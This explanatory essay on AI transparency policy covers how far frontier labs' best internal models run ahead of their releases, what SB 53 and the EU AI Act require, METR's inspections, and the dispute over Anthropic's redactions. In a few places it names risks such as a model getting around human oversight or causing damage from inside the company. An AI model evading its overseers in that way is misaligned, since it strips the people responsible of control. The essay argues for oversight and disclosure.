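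People who defend computer systems need to know what attackers will soon be able to do. In the 63 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Claude Fable 5, selected organisations could use Mythos Preview to find weaknesses in their own systems, and everyone else at least had a warning. If Anthropic had said nothing until June, most defenders would have had no notice. Defenders also can't assume that a private model is harmless until its release, since someone could steal it or it could cause damage from inside the company.

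Lawmakers can spend months debating a risk that has already changed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. The public learned this on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. If research was moving at twice its earlier pace, it advanced as much in those 113 days as it previously would have in more than seven months.

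### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has explicit rules on internal use. They apply to companies with annual revenues above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish a framework explaining how it manages several kinds of risk, including catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models, such as the risk that a model gets around human oversight. "Catastrophic" means, roughly, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

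The company must also send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. The statute exempts these summaries from the state's public records law, so the office may learn of a dangerous private model from them, but the public won't.

California's SB 53 requires companies to publish a transparency report when they release a new model. The report must include the release date, which outsiders nearly always know already. To work out the lag, they also need the date when training ended, but the law doesn't require companies to report it.

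Charnock and colleagues complain that the law doesn't specify what companies must disclose about internal models. A summary could meet the requirement without including any scores or dates. It could also miss a jump, because a company might honestly judge the risk of catastrophe to be low both before and after its best model gained eight ECI points. Even with ideal summaries, a model that staff start using the day after the company sends one might not appear in the next for three months. At 15 ECI points a year, capabilities would advance by almost four points in that time.

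### Does the EU's AI Act cover private models?

The European Union's AI Act never uses the phrase "internal deployment", and Pistillo treats whether the Act covers such use as an open question. His commentary describes several ways the Act might apply and the exceptions that might prevent it from applying.

The best argument for coverage is the Act's definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system for the provider's own use in the EU. If a company's engineers in Dublin use an unreleased system for their work, the company seems to have put it into service there. The Act also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems, and foreign companies whose systems produce output used in the EU. That last rule might apply to code that an unreleased system writes in California for a product running in Europe.

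The argument against starts from the difference between systems and models. The Act's duties for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it to others in the course of business. A company that keeps a model to itself hasn't done that. The Act also exempts AI that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development before a product is on the market or in service. A recital, one of the introductory passages that guide interpretation, says the duties for models shouldn't apply to purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights.

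Each of these exemptions has a limit. A model that also answers customers' questions or writes code for commercial products isn't used only for research, and its work may well be essential to a product. The hardest case is a model used only to help build its successor. Pistillo considers the exemption for scientific research especially complex, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether a company's secret commercial research counts as scientific. The case for coverage seems stronger for systems than for models, and it is weak for a model that a company uses only for research and never sells, even though such a model could account for most of the company's hidden gap.

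Models that a company does intend to sell in the EU are easier for regulators to see. The Act requires the company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model's training compute passing a set threshold, or of the company learning that it will. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply. The code also requires a developer's report on a model to describe how the developer has used it, including to develop other models. Charnock and colleagues note that the code, like SB 53, doesn't settle which details companies should disclose or make public.

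The unclear boundary between research and deployment that Kwon and Casper complain about also matters here. Because companies can keep retraining an internal system, an assessment may describe a version that staff no longer use by the time a regulator reads it.

### Inspection by invitation

Companies have given outsiders more through voluntary agreements than these laws require them to publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of early 2026, the four participating companies shared their best internal models, the models' unedited written reasoning, and private information about how their staff used AI and how fast capabilities were improving. METR designed the exercise to examine companies at regular intervals, regardless of what they were about to release. Reviews tied to releases would miss any model that a company never released.

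Before approving the use of its private information, any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. They received a draft a week before publication but couldn't veto the final report.

METR disclosed how its need for good relations with the companies affected the work. It left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. As a result, readers could not tell from the report which of the four had the largest hidden gap. A commenter under METR's summary objected that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

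In an essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside the leading companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman supported giving independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. By 15 October, six METR employees had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Not seeing the design could make a capability jump harder to explain, since a design change is one possible cause.

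Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or Anthropic's practices. It can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute them without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, for example, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons part of Anthropic's August report and needs permission to publish. CNA cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Some experts doubt that evaluators can be independent when the companies choose them.

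OpenAI had tried a smaller version before the September promises. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI escorted the researchers on site and required their work devices to stay in the building. It received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The evaluators expect more openness next time. Anthropic's terms are better for outside readers in this respect, because readers who know that something is missing can discount the conclusion.

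### The dispute over redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages in the autumn of 2026. Before the public version came out on 5 November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that redactions had affected the evidence. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

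Anthropic told METR that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, expanded on this reason in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that explaining what was driving the speed-up would have given rivals a roadmap and worsened the risks METR worries about. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the costs and benefits, and he promised that the company would publish its own analysis of its pace.

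METR responded that the public now had to rely on METR's judgment more than was ideal. Brinsa (2026) wrote more sharply in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public got "the verdict without the evidence".

Brinsa's best example is Anthropic's August risk report, which had a public and a private version. Anthropic publicly reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just under two. It added that the true figure could exceed two, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

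Anthropic's public wording was accurate if the true figure was 1.97, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. A number with a margin of error would have prevented that misunderstanding without explaining how Anthropic achieved the speed-up.

McCandlish's argument is strong for research methods, which a rival could copy, but much weaker for dates and overall rates. METR published the months in which three private models finished training and its estimate of 1.9, with an interval, so Anthropic evidently decided that rivals could know them. Other details, such as how much of the gain came from data and how much from better algorithms, fall in between because they might be useful to both rivals and outside observers. Publishing more would not necessarily have settled the matter. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its researchers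 and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

The same problem existed on a smaller scale in the spring. When METR assessed Anthropic's February risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it had access to a version with five passages that the public couldn't read and to some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of faster research. Outside review can still improve what the public sees. When METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines they had discussed.

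### Which disclosures would reveal a jump?

The most useful disclosures for detecting a jump need not be the most expensive ones. The table compares four options.

| Disclosure | What outsiders could learn | Commercial cost |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot date, published on release | Whether a change in the lag explains the step | Very low |
| Completion dates of versions that the company skipped | Whether one release combines several steps | Low, if published afterwards |
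| Score of the best internal model every 90 days | The hidden gap, any jump and any change of pace | High if immediate, lower after a delay |
| Regular risk summary | Whether the company thinks a danger threshold is near | Low |

Publishing a snapshot date once the model is on sale does the company almost no harm, because rivals can already test the model. They would learn how long the company takes to prepare a release, but not how to build the model. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the exact date would show whether the lag was two months or five. Publishing the date as soon as training ends would do more harm, since it would warn competitors of a coming launch. Charnock and colleagues recognise this problem for information about new pretraining runs, and suggest giving auditors and regulators sensitive details about how models are related, then releasing them to the public after a short delay.

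Snapshot dates don't help with models that are never released, so outsiders need regular reports of those models' benchmark scores. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report benchmark results for each major update to an internal model, or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Under that rule, Anthropic would have had to report on Mythos Preview around late February, when its staff began using it, about six weeks before the announcement.

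Even with regular scores, outside observers need time to detect a change of pace. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of two ECI points. With two scores three months apart, the standard error of the estimated annual rate is about 11 points, too large to distinguish 15 points a year from 30. It falls to just under 6 points with three scores over six months, and to 2.5 with five scores over a year. Observers would see a sudden jump of eight points at once, but they would need at least half a year of data to be fairly confident that the pace of progress had doubled.

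Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the hard benchmarks they recommend take a lot of computing power and are difficult to run reliably, and that the best models may already be close to the top scores. They argue that the burden is modest because companies routinely run such tests for releases. Disclosing the results raises a bigger problem, because a rival that sees a big private lead may put more of its chips into internal research. Disclosure could therefore speed up the race it is meant to help people monitor.

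Publishing each internal score six months late would reduce that risk, because at the old pace the company's best model would by then score 7.5 points higher. Regulators could receive the same score immediately and in confidence. OpenAI has published years of internal log-perplexity measurements without describing how it trained the models, so a long record of scores need not reveal methods.

Charnock and colleagues also want companies to disclose what share of the computing power they use to run models goes to internal models. A sharp rise in that share could be an early sign that a company has a private model worth using heavily. Rivals would find the figure informative too, so Charnock and colleagues suggest giving them only a rough or rescaled version and keeping the details for regulators.

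Governments can learn from risk summaries whether a company believes its private models are dangerous, and the summaries reveal little to competitors. But companies write them in relation to thresholds, and capability can rise a long way between one threshold and the next, so forecasters may not be able to judge the pace of progress from them. California's quarterly summaries would be far more useful for this if each one had to include the date and score of the company's best internal model. The Office of Emergency Services could receive both without making either public.
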